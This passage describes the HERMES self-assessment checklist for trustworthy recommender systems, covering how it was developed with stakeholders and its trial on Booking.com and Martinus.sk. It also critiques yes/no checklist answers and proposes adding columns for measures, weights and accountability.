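A team that wants to examine its own recommender can start with a checklist from HERMES, a Slovak research project. In *Validated self-assessment and checklist for Trustworthy RS*, Kompan describes how the researchers developed it with an e-commerce company. They grouped stakeholders by how strongly the system could affect them and how much influence they had over its design, and tried to recruit people who were affected but had little influence. Participants rated 31 values from the list by Stray and colleagues. The researchers used each group's ten highest-rated values to write scenarios for three-hour workshops with business staff, outside stakeholders and developers. They then turned the values into technical solutions using a simplified form of van de Poel's hierarchy.

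The checklist has 23 items. Many concern control and explanation, such as letting users edit the preferences the system has stored or permanently switch off personalisation. Others affect the ranking, for example by keeping out paid content that conflicts with users' interests. One covers whether the platform collects statistics that would show if it disadvantages any group, and whether it has a way to correct this.

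Kompan reports a trial on two real services, the travel site Booking.com and the Slovak bookshop Martinus.sk.

| Answer | Booking.com | Martinus.sk |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 5 |
| No | 8 | 11 |
| Not available | 9 | 7 |

The researchers could not answer some of the most important questions about either service, including whether it profiles people using sensitive information, lets advertising override users' interests or checks for disadvantaged groups. Each company's own staff could answer these questions, so the list is more useful for self-assessment than for an outside audit. The researchers did find that users can switch off personalisation on Booking.com but not on Martinus.sk. Article 38 applies to Booking.com because of its size but not to the smaller bookshop, which fits the idea that platforms respond to precise legal duties.

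A yes on the checklist can still mean very little. Both services got a yes for recommending items with the "desired" degree of novelty, but the checklist doesn't record who desired it or how much weight it has in the ranking. In 2018, Facebook could have ticked a box for promoting meaningful interaction. A team could guard against this by adding four columns to the checklist: the measure for each item, its weight or limit in the current ranking, the person who can change that weight, and the date when someone last asked the people affected whether the measure still matched what they meant.
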